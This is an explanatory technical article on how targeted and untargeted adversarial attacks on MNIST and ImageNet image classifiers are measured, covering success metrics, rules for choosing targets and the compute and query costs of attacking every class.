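# Targeted and untargeted attack evaluation on MNIST and ImageNet

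## What the two kinds of attack measure

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. An adversarial attack alters the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier output a wrong label. Researchers mostly use these attacks to test classifiers, by attacking a set of images and reporting how often the label changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one wrong class chosen beforehand.

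The possible gap between targeted and untargeted results depends on the number of classes. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 10 classes, while ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000. Some evaluations run targeted attacks toward every wrong class on MNIST but untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The resulting percentages aren't directly comparable, because a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

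### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

For each image, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores, called logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 5, 4 and 1. Softmax gives about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the classifier outputs the first class. An untargeted attack only needs to raise the second logit above the first. An attack that targets the third class has to close a gap of 4 with the first class and also overtake the second.

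Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make, measured by a norm. The $L_0$ norm counts altered pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

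With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) allows an $L_\infty$ change of 0.3 on MNIST. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) allows 16/255, or about 0.06, on ImageNet. The same limit, ε, can make some images much harder to recognize than others. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while 0.2 makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, another 10-class dataset, unrecognizable. At 0.5 the test is meaningless, because the attack can turn every image into the same flat grey.

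Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a widely used attack within a fixed budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that other gradient-based attacks will not do significantly better. PGD starts from a point inside the budget, usually a random one, and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives a chosen class a low probability. It then shifts every pixel by a small step, either to raise the loss for the true class (untargeted) or to lower the loss for the target class (targeted). It moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and repeats.

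With $y$ for the true class, $t$ for the target, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the move back inside the budget, the two versions are:

$$\text{untargeted: } x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x_k,y)\big)$$

$$\text{targeted: } x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x_k,t)\big)$$

Other attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack, have no budget and look for the smallest change that works. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, so the useful result is the distance between the original input and the altered one.

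Computing these gradients requires full access to the model, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can make adversarial images on a different model and try them on the target model, which researchers call transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of adversarial images that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

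### MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Yadav and Bottou, *Cold Case*, 2019). Each image is greyscale and has 28 × 28 pixels, so an attacker has 784 numbers to change. Classifiers make few mistakes on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's, for example, labels 99.5% of the test images correctly before any attack.

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the 1,000-class subset that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, and attack evaluations typically use the validation images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, takes one validation image from each class. Inception v3, the ImageNet network that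 Carlini and Wagner attack, takes a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, as input. Some classes are similar to each other, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

### Three counts with overlapping names

After an attack, researchers can count three different things, and papers use overlapping names for them. An ImageNet classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing provides an example of all three. This defence pushes the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the classifier with $\epsilon=16/255$, choosing target classes at random for the targeted attacks.

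| Count | An attacked image counts if the classifier outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target hit rate | the chosen target class | 98.6% |
| Misclassification under a targeted attack | any wrong class, though the attack aimed at one | 99.4% |
| Untargeted success rate | any wrong class, after an attack with no target | 99.9% |

The middle figure is 100% minus the 0.6% accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues measured under targeted attack. If both percentages cover the same images, about 0.8% of the images were assigned to a class that was neither correct nor the target. The three counts are nearly equal here because the attack almost always worked. They could differ more with a weaker attack or a more robust classifier.

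The middle count causes the most confusion because it is often reported as an accuracy. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which introduced the defence, gives all its ImageNet accuracies under targeted attack. Its figure of 27.9%, for unreleased models, is the share of images that kept their correct label while an attack tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class. Readers usually take "robust accuracy" to mean the share that would survive an untargeted attack, which this figure does not measure.

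It is hard to tell from a metric's name what it counts. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, lists "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for the same quantity, the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified under attack. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses both a fooling rate and a targeted success rate to measure the same targeted attacks. "Attack success rate" can mean any of the three counts, so readers need the paper's definition to know which one it reports.

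The result also depends on the denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 75% of images correctly before an attack and 60% after it, and the attack corrects none of the original mistakes. Over all images, the error rate after the attack is 40%. Over the images that were classified correctly before the attack, the success rate is 15 out of 75, or 20%. *SAIPAS* and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* both use the second denominator, but Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. For an MNIST classifier with 99.5% accuracy, the choice changes the result by at most half a percentage point. On harder datasets the difference can be large, and two models tested on the same list of images may be scored on different subsets of it.

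A classifier may mistakenly put an image in the target class even before a targeted attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) removes such images, along with images that truly belong to the target class, before computing a hit rate for each target. Removing the misclassified images changes very little when the classifier is accurate.

### Any one of K−1 targets

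For an image that the classifier labels correctly, a wrong class is reachable if the classifier assigns that class to some image within the budget. An ideal untargeted attack, which always finds a misclassified image within the budget if one exists, succeeds exactly when at least one of the $K-1$ wrong classes is reachable. This is because every misclassified image has some wrong label $t$, so it also counts as a success for an attack targeting $t$, and every successful targeted attack produces a misclassified image. Gowal and colleagues define an "attackable" input in the same way and call the reachable classes "confusing classes".

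This gives a bound that is handy when a paper reports only one of the counts. Let $m$ be the number of reachable classes for an image. Untargeted success $u$ is the share of images with $m\ge 1$. If the evaluation draws each target uniformly at random from the wrong classes, the target hit rate $h$ is the average of $m/(K-1)$. An image with any reachable class has between 1 and $K-1$ of them, so for ideal attacks

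$$h\;\le\;u\;\le\;(K-1)\,h .$$

On MNIST, which has 10 classes, the untargeted success rate can be at most nine times the random-target hit rate. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it can be up to 999 times as high, so a low random-target hit rate is almost no evidence of how often untargeted attacks succeed.

In the extreme case, every image has exactly one reachable wrong class. Untargeted attacks would then succeed 100% of the time on both datasets. A uniformly random wrong target would match the reachable class 1 time in 9 on MNIST (about 11%) and 1 time in 999 on ImageNet (about 0.1%). An evaluator who ran this targeted test on 1,000 ImageNet images would expect about one success, and would see none about 37% of the time. The classifier would look almost invulnerable, even though an attacker could get a wrong label for every image.

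Equal hit rates can mislead in the same way. A random-target hit rate of 11% corresponds to one reachable class per image on MNIST and to 111 on ImageNet. If an attack could make an ImageNet classifier label a photograph of a dog as any of the other 119 breeds, but as nothing else, the hit rate for that photograph would be 12%.

Real classifiers can be at the opposite extreme, where every wrong class is reachable. Carlini and Wagner reached every target they tried on an undefended MNIST network, and the 98.6% success rate of Engstrom and colleagues implies that nearly all of the 999 wrong classes were reachable for a typical image. When every wrong class is reachable, $h$ and $u$ are equal, whatever the number of classes. They differ when the budget is tight or the defence is partly effective, which are the cases people most want to know about.

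All of this assumes that an attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists, which real attacks sometimes fail to do. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional classifier with three classes, where only one wrong class is reachable and it lies in one direction from the image. An untargeted attack that starts on the wrong side moves towards the unreachable class and gets stuck. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, while one attempt at each of the two targets always succeeds. They also compared the attacks on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an attack was possible, the untargeted attack with two starts succeeded 96.16% of the time, falling to 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable. Trying both targets succeeded every time. This is a theorem for linear models, but for deep networks Gowal and colleagues could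 construct examples where either attack does better.

A measured untargeted success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the ideal one, and the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner had made a similar point about distances: an untargeted attack needs less computation than attacking every class and keeping the closest result, but is often less accurate. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacks are implemented. Many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class, and these goals are not exact opposites. They recommend trying both kinds of attack.

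### Which attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks out of their study and call them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Kurakin and colleagues write that targeted attacks are "much weaker". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treats this as a factual dispute, runs both kinds of attack, and sides with Kurakin and colleagues.

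The dispute is mostly about how to rank attacks. Carlini and Wagner rank them by what the attacker can achieve. By that standard targeted attacks are stronger, because an attacker who can produce any label can also produce a wrong one, and the reverse does not follow. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) explain in *You Only Query Once* that a targeted attack is harder because the image has to land in the region of one particular class instead of anywhere outside the true one, especially when there are many classes. The other side ranks attacks by how often they succeed or how far they lower accuracy. By that standard an ideal untargeted attack always does at least as well as a targeted one, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

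Engstrom and colleagues state that an attack is stronger if it can produce targeted examples, but a defence is weaker if it withstands only targeted attacks. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so withstanding them is weaker evidence that a defence is robust.

The evidence on the "weaker" side comes from Kurakin and colleagues' report on a 2017 contest with ImageNet-like images, in which attackers had to fool defences they could not inspect. The best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry 0.40. But the targeted score counted only images classified as the target, so an image assigned to a third class scored nothing even though the defence had misclassified it. The two scores therefore count different events, and both depend on transfer. Lindqvist also takes the remark to cover "worst-case" targeted attacks, meaning attacks on the hardest class, but in the contest an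 attack's worst-case score was its result against the defence that resisted it best.

Lindqvist's own experiments make a fairer comparison because they report accuracy under both attacks. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, untargeted PGD cut accuracy from 84.3% to 10.9%, and PGD with random targets cut it to 44.9%. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy more, as the any-of-$(K-1)$ relation predicts.

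The results for the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack are harder to believe. On MNIST, accuracy was 0.8% under the untargeted version and 98.3% under the targeted version, so at most 1.7% of images can have reached their target. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success on the same dataset with their best loss functions, whether the target was random, the easiest or the hardest. Lindqvist ran 1,000 iterations to their 10,000, but they found that 1,000 usually came close to the best result. One targeted setting raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.3% to 85.7%. This attack has no fixed budget, and Carlini and colleagues treat failure by an unbounded attack as a sign that someone has applied it incorrectly, which seems the likelier explanation here too.

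## What it costs to attack every class

The cost of aiming a targeted attack at every wrong class grows with the number of classes. For a gradient attack such as PGD, the total number of steps is

$$N\times(K-1)\times S\times R$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $K-1$ the number of wrong classes, $S$ the steps in each run and $R$ the number of restarts, meaning runs from different random starting points. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the number of passes is twice the number of steps.

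The first two factors give the number of image–target pairs. The MNIST test set has 10,000 × 9 = 90,000 pairs, and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 × 999 = 49.95 million, or 555 times as many. The extra images account for a factor of 5 and the extra classes for a factor of 111. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports what it describes as the first white-box evaluation of ImageNet models on a million images. The full ImageNet run has about 50 times as many pairs as that evaluation had images.

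### Passes per image

AutoAttack is a useful yardstick. It is a fixed suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as a minimum test for new defences. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count the passes it makes on one image if all four attacks run to the end:

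| Part of AutoAttack | Target classes | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD variant, untargeted | none | 200 |
| PGD variant, targeted | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works | 9 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | none | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,727 |

MALT, their own attack, needs 1,900 passes. It spends 100 on choosing nine target classes and the rest on the targeted PGD variant.

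A 100-step targeted attack on all 999 wrong ImageNet classes takes 999 × 200 = 199,800 passes per image, about 20 times the AutoAttack total. Extending both of AutoAttack's targeted attacks from 9 classes to 999 would raise the suite's total to about 508,000 passes, 52 times the usual number. Melamed and colleagues say AutoAttack targets only nine classes because of running time. MNIST has only nine wrong classes, so the standard suite already attacks all of them.

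Running the 100-step attack on every class over the whole test set takes 18 million passes on MNIST and about 10 billion on ImageNet. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses a shorter, 20-step targeted PGD attack on ImageNet, but running it on all 999 targets would still take 39,960 passes per image, four times as many as AutoAttack.

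The numbers of steps and restarts can matter as much as the number of classes. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions on the small datasets, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of a constant that weights the loss against the size of the change. That is 200,000 steps for one image and one target, about twice as many as a 100-step attack on all 999 ImageNet classes. Restarts can require just as much computation. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) mentions two defences that took up to 10,000 restarts of PGD to break on MNIST. An evaluator with a fixed compute budget therefore has to trade targets against steps and restarts.

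### Number of classes and image size

The formula assumes that a step takes the same amount of computation however many classes there are. This is roughly true of PGD, but not of untargeted FAB. At each step, untargeted FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and each other class as a flat surface, then moves towards the nearest one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) explains that this requires the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each input value, so both computation and memory grow with $K$.

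The Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries for an MNIST classifier and 1,000 × 268,203, or about 268 million, for Inception v3 on ImageNet. At four bytes per entry, the ImageNet Jacobian takes up about 1.1 gigabytes for one image at one step. In their AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein call the resource requirements prohibitive on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and they report no untargeted FAB results for either. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, where the attack ran without trouble, so the obstacle on CIFAR-100 was the number of classes.

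The targeted version of FAB needs only the gradient of one difference, the target's logit minus the true class's logit, which takes the same amount of computation with 10 classes or 1,000. The target only guides the search, and any wrong label still counts as a success. Running the attack on every wrong class would make the computation grow with the number of classes $K$ again, since 1,000 classes would require 999 separate runs.

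JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, also failed to run on ImageNet, but because of image size. It changes a few pixels at a time, and at each step it searches all pairs of input values for the one that best raises the target class's score while lowering the others. Carlini and Wagner put the work per step at $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, for a 299 × 299 colour image. The same calculation for MNIST gives 784², or about 615,000. A two-class classifier would have the same problem with 299 × 299 colour images.

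Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA's success rate dropped dramatically without the search over pairs, so they recorded the attack as always failing on ImageNet. The 0% in their results means the attack took too much computation to run. It isn't evidence that ImageNet classifiers resist changes to a few pixels, since Carlini and Wagner's own $L_0$ attack reached its target every time.

Larger images and networks also make each pass slower. The FAB paper reports that untargeted FAB with ten restarts took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images and 2,268 seconds for 50 images from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. That is about 0.16 seconds per MNIST image and 45 seconds per Restricted ImageNet image, a factor of about 280 with almost the same number of classes. If that ratio held for a targeted attack on full ImageNet, the 555-fold difference in pairs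 would become a difference of roughly 150,000 times in computing time. This estimate is rough because running times depend on the networks and the hardware. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact running times because they had made one of their own attacks 10 to 100 times faster by running hundreds of attacks in parallel, and they hadn't done the same for the others.

### Attacks that train a network for each target

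Some attacks replace the step-by-step search with a generator, a network that learns to produce the altered image in a single step. Most of the computation then happens during training rather than during the attack. According to *Dual-Flow* (2025), each early generator targeted a single class, so attacking every class meant training a separate network for each one.

*CAG* (2019) compares its method on ImageNet with GAP, a generator of this type, but trains GAP networks for only five randomly chosen classes per architecture, citing a lack of resources to train 1,000. At 30 megabytes per network, covering all 1,000 classes would take about 30 gigabytes of storage, while CAG's single network, which takes the target class as an input, needs 222 megabytes. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) describes an intermediate option that covers ImageNet with 20 generators of 50 classes each.

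Training can be slow even when classes share a network. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares three multi-target methods on 200 ImageNet classes and reports training times of about 1.5, 10 and 28 hours for one pass through the training images. Once a generator that covers all the classes has been trained, though, attacking each image–target pair takes little more computation than one forward pass. Researchers mostly use these attacks to test transfer to other models.

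### Queries in black-box attacks

An attacker without access to the gradients has to query the model by submitting altered images and reading the scores it returns. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack against Inception v3 on ImageNet, both untargeted and with a random target for each image. The mean and median query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Norm | Attack | Mean queries | Median queries | Query limit | Failures |
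|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Untargeted | 197 | 24 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| $L_\infty$ | Random target | 4,584 | 2,859 | 100,000 | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | Untargeted | 1,100 | 385 | 10,000 | 7.1% |
| $L_2$ | Random target | 19,794 | 15,946 | 60,000 | 33.5% |

A third of the targeted $L_2$ runs failed after using all 60,000 queries, so averaging only the successful runs understates how many queries the attack needs. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, the $L_2$ attack averages about 33,000 queries with a target and 1,700 without. Attacking a random target then takes about 20 times as many queries as an untargeted attack under either norm. At the $L_\infty$ average, attacking all 999 targets would take about 4.6 million queries per image. Even with one target per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the $L_2$ test from 1,000 images to 200 because of the computation it required.

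The loss function may account for some of the extra queries. Square Attack normally compares the class it is attacking with the highest-scoring other class. This wasted queries in targeted runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring other class kept changing, so successive changes to the image cancelled each other out. They noticed the problem particularly on ImageNet, which has many classes, and switched to cross-entropy loss for the targeted runs.

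Targeted attacks need more queries, so they succeed less often under the same query limit. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. With a random target, success fell from 81% to 53% for Square Attack with cross-entropy loss, and from 43% to 14% for SimBA, another query-based attack. A low targeted success rate from a black-box attack may therefore mean only that the attack ran out of queries.

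### Why early stopping helps less on robust models

The 9,727 passes are a worst case. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so the average number of passes depends on how many images survive. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured the passes AutoAttack used on 1,000 images per model. Under $L_\infty$ limits, it used 183 to 195 passes per image on three CIFAR-10 models that ended with no robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it used 2,794 for a model with 27.7% robust accuracy and 5,347 for one with 53.9%.

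These numbers are close to what they would be if each surviving image took the full 9,727 passes and the rest took very few. For the model with 53.9% robust accuracy, the survivors account for about 5,240 of the 5,347 passes, or 98%. Early stopping saves no passes on images that survive every attack, and a robust model has many such images.

Melamed and colleagues found that MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet, as expected from the pass counts. On CIFAR-100 it was only about 3.5 times as fast, which they attribute to fewer images reaching AutoAttack's later stages.

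Robust models may also have few images of moderate difficulty. When Tariolle and Yger attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50 images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or still hadn't succeeded when the budget ran out for most of the images. Only 9 or 10 were in between.

The gap widens with 999 targets. On an undefended model, the attack will usually succeed on the first target, so it can skip the other 998 and finish within 200 passes. On the ImageNet model with 53.9% robust accuracy, the images that AutoAttack failed to break would alone bring the average to about 108,000 passes per image. That figure would be lower if targeting a class AutoAttack hadn't tried broke some of them.

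This all applies only when any wrong label counts as a success. An evaluator who wants to know which classes are reachable has to try all 999, even after the first success. Early stopping can then shorten each run but can't reduce the number of runs. If every run succeeded after 10 of its 100 steps, the total would fall from 199,800 passes to about 20,000, which is still twice the full AutoAttack count.

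### When the full run is affordable

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer images. Attacking all 999 classes on 1,000 images takes about 200 million passes, less than half of what AutoAttack would need in the worst case for the full validation set of 50,000. A sample of 1,000 is also normal for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used that many, as did Croce and Hein, who ran the complete test sets for the smaller datasets. Using fewer images increases sampling error. For an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

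On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine wrong classes for 1,000 images, which makes 9,000 image-target pairs. On ImageNet, they also used 1,000 images but limited the targets to 100 random classes "for efficiency reasons", which makes 100,000 pairs instead of 999,000.

Cutting the number of attack steps is riskier than testing fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates CIFAR models on a quarter of the test images, with 40 steps instead of 100, and leaves FAB out of AutoAttack. The first two changes reduce the computation for the gradient attacks to a tenth. A random subset of images can change the measured accuracy in either direction, while shorter runs and missing attacks tend to raise it because they miss some adversarial examples that a full evaluation would find.

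Another option is to start with attacks that take little compute, then attack every class only on the images the model still classifies correctly. Croce and Hein report 27.6% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images. Attacking every class on the remaining 276 images would take about 55 million passes, instead of 200 million for the whole sample. Skipping the other images doesn't change robust accuracy, since they already count as failures of the classifier.

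This shortcut gives the wrong target hit rate, however. The surviving images are the ones with the fewest reachable classes, so measuring only them would make the classifier look more robust than it is. To measure the hit rate, the evaluator should choose images at random before running any attack.

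## How the choice of target class changes the result

A targeted evaluation that doesn't try every wrong class needs a rule for choosing each image's target. This rule can affect the result as much as the attack does. When Carlini and Wagner ran a single-step gradient attack on MNIST, it succeeded on every image when the target was the easiest wrong class and on none when the target was the hardest.

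### The target rules

Carlini and Wagner chose target classes in three ways. For the average case, they picked one wrong class at random for each image. For the best and worst cases, they attacked every wrong class and reported the one that was easiest or hardest to reach. "Best" means best for the attacker, so "easiest" and "hardest" are clearer names. Other studies target the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, or use a published list of images that gives a target for each.

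| Target rule | Target class for each image | Question it answers | Attacks per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A wrong class drawn uniformly | How often can an attacker get an arbitrary label? | 1 |
| Easiest | The wrong class that needs the least change | How close is the nearest mistake? | $K-1$ |
| Hardest | The wrong class that needs the most change | Can an attacker get every label? | $K-1$ |
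| Least likely | The class with the lowest probability before the attack | Can an attacker cause a mistake far from the truth? | 1 |
| Fixed list | The target that the list gives | Which of two attacks does better on the same task? | 1 |

Evaluators who can't attack every class sometimes approximate the easiest target by trying the highest-scoring wrong classes.

For ideal attacks with a fixed budget, the easiest-target rule gives the untargeted success rate $u$, and the random rule gives the average hit rate $h$. An attack on the hardest target succeeds only when all $K-1$ wrong classes are reachable. Suppose that 40% of images have no reachable wrong class, 40% have a third of the wrong classes reachable, and 20% have all of them reachable. The success rate against this classifier is then 60% for the easiest target, 33% for a random one and 20% for the hardest.

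Images that the classifier already gets wrong distort the easiest-target result, because they need no change. Carlini and Wagner point out that a classifier with 80% accuracy would give a distance of zero on 20% of images. On ImageNet, they therefore attacked only images that the network classified correctly. Their MNIST network makes too few mistakes for this to matter much.

### The least-likely class

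In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the least-likely-class method to cause more interesting mistakes on ImageNet. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all clearly distinct. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack might only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a mistake such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

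The target is the class with the lowest probability on the original image:

$$y_{LL}=\arg\min_y\, p(y\mid x)$$

The attack then takes repeated gradient steps towards that class. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, each step changes a pixel by 1, and the number of steps is the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. With a budget of $\epsilon=16$, the attack therefore takes 20 steps.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the targeted method's effect on accuracy using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They counted an image as an error if the classifier put it in any wrong class, whether or not that was the target. The figure of more than 99% that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) give for the method in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* is also a misclassification rate, and the rate at which images reached the target class could be lower.

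*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compares the least-likely-class attack with an untargeted attack that takes the same number of steps. The undefended Inception v3 network had 78.3% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 16, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 25.9%, and the least-likely-class attack reduced it to 0.7%. An ideal untargeted attack would do at least as well as any targeted one, so this one must have missed adversarial images for about a quarter of the dataset. A difficult target can therefore give a better estimate of robust accuracy than a weak untargeted attack, even though an attacker who only wants a mistake has no reason to choose a difficult target.

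Label leaking is another reason to avoid single-step attacks that use the true label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio coined the term after they trained a network on single-step untargeted attacks and it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They think the network learned to recognize the simple pattern that the attack added, which depended on the true label. They recommended single-step attacks that don't use the true label, and aiming at the least likely class or a random one avoids the problem. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, so it isn't a reason to prefer a particular target rule for PGD.

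The least likely class isn't necessarily the hardest to reach, because it is chosen from the probabilities for the original image, and difficulty depends on how the logits change as the attack alters that image. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* adds that the least likely class can depend on the background, other objects in the picture or label noise. It also differs between classifiers, so two networks tested with the least-likely rule may have different targets for the same image, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

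### Carlini and Wagner's distances

The best-known comparison of rules for choosing the target class is about ten years old and covers undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner measured how far their three attacks had to move an image to reach each kind of target. All the attacks in this table succeeded on every image, so the means include them all. The last column is the third distance divided by the first.

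| Dataset | Norm | Easiest | Average | Hardest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | $L_2$ | 0.32* | 0.96 | 2.22* | 6.9 |
| MNIST | $L_0$ | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_0$ | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | $L_0$ | 48* | 410 | 5,200* | 108 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
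| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$ | 0.004* | 0.006 | 0.01* | 2.5 |

The asterisks mark an inconsistency in the paper. The text describes approximating the best and worst cases on ImageNet by sampling 100 target classes, but the column headings are "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", so it isn't clear which procedure produced the numbers. Either way, any error in the best-case distance makes it too large, because the easiest class may be outside the sample or an untargeted attack may miss it. If the attack finds distances close to the minimum, any error in the worst-case distance makes it too small, because neither procedure is sure to find the hardest class. The true ratio on ImageNet is therefore probably higher than 6.9.

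The choice of target class matters more on ImageNet than on MNIST. Under $L_2$, moving from the easiest target to an average one increases the distance by 29% on MNIST and triples it on ImageNet. The number of classes probably explains some of this difference, but CIFAR-10 has as many classes as MNIST and a larger ratio of average-target to easiest-target distance. Some of the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST comes from the CIFAR-10 network's 80% accuracy, since images it already misclassifies lower the easiest-target mean. If a fifth of the images had a distance of zero, removing them would lower the ratio to about 2.4, still above MNIST's 1.29.

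The raw $L_2$ distances don't show which dataset is easier to attack, because they depend on the number of input values. An attack that changes each of $n$ values by $\delta$ has an $L_2$ distance of $\delta\sqrt{n}$. Since $\sqrt{n}$ is 28 for an MNIST image and about 518 for an Inception v3 input, the same change per value gives a distance 18.5 times as large on ImageNet. The measured average distance was smaller on ImageNet, at 0.96 against 1.76 on MNIST, so the typical change per value was about 34 times smaller. The networks and images also differ, so even the change per value doesn't show which dataset is easier to attack.

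Carlini and Wagner also say that an ImageNet attack changes more pixels than an MNIST attack but a smaller fraction of the image, because ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels. This is true for an average target, where the attack changes 0.5% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.0% on MNIST. In the last column the order reverses, with 5.8% on ImageNet and 4.2% on MNIST. The choice of target rule therefore determines which dataset appears to need the larger fraction of changed pixels.

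Weak attacks are even more sensitive to how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner also tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and a version that takes many small steps. They searched for the smallest step size that worked, so a failure means no step size produced the target label.

| Attack | Dataset | Easiest | Average | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
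| Single-step | MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Single-step | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| Single-step | ImageNet | 100%* | 2% | 0%* |
| Multi-step | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step | ImageNet | 100%* | 99% | 98%* |

With an average target, the single-step attack succeeded about half the time on both ten-class datasets but only 2% of the time on ImageNet. Part of the difference is chance, since a random wrong label matches the target far more often with ten classes than with 1,000. The multi-step attack reached nearly every target on all three datasets, so the low ImageNet rate reflects a limit of the single-step attack, not the network's resistance to targeted attacks.

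Mean distances can also mislead when an attack often fails, because they usually include only successful attempts. With one of the weaker loss functions that Carlini and Wagner tried on MNIST, the mean distance fell from 4.55 for the easiest target to 2.93 for the hardest. Hard targets seem closer here because the success rate also fell, from 80% to 18%, leaving only the images that were easiest to change in the mean.

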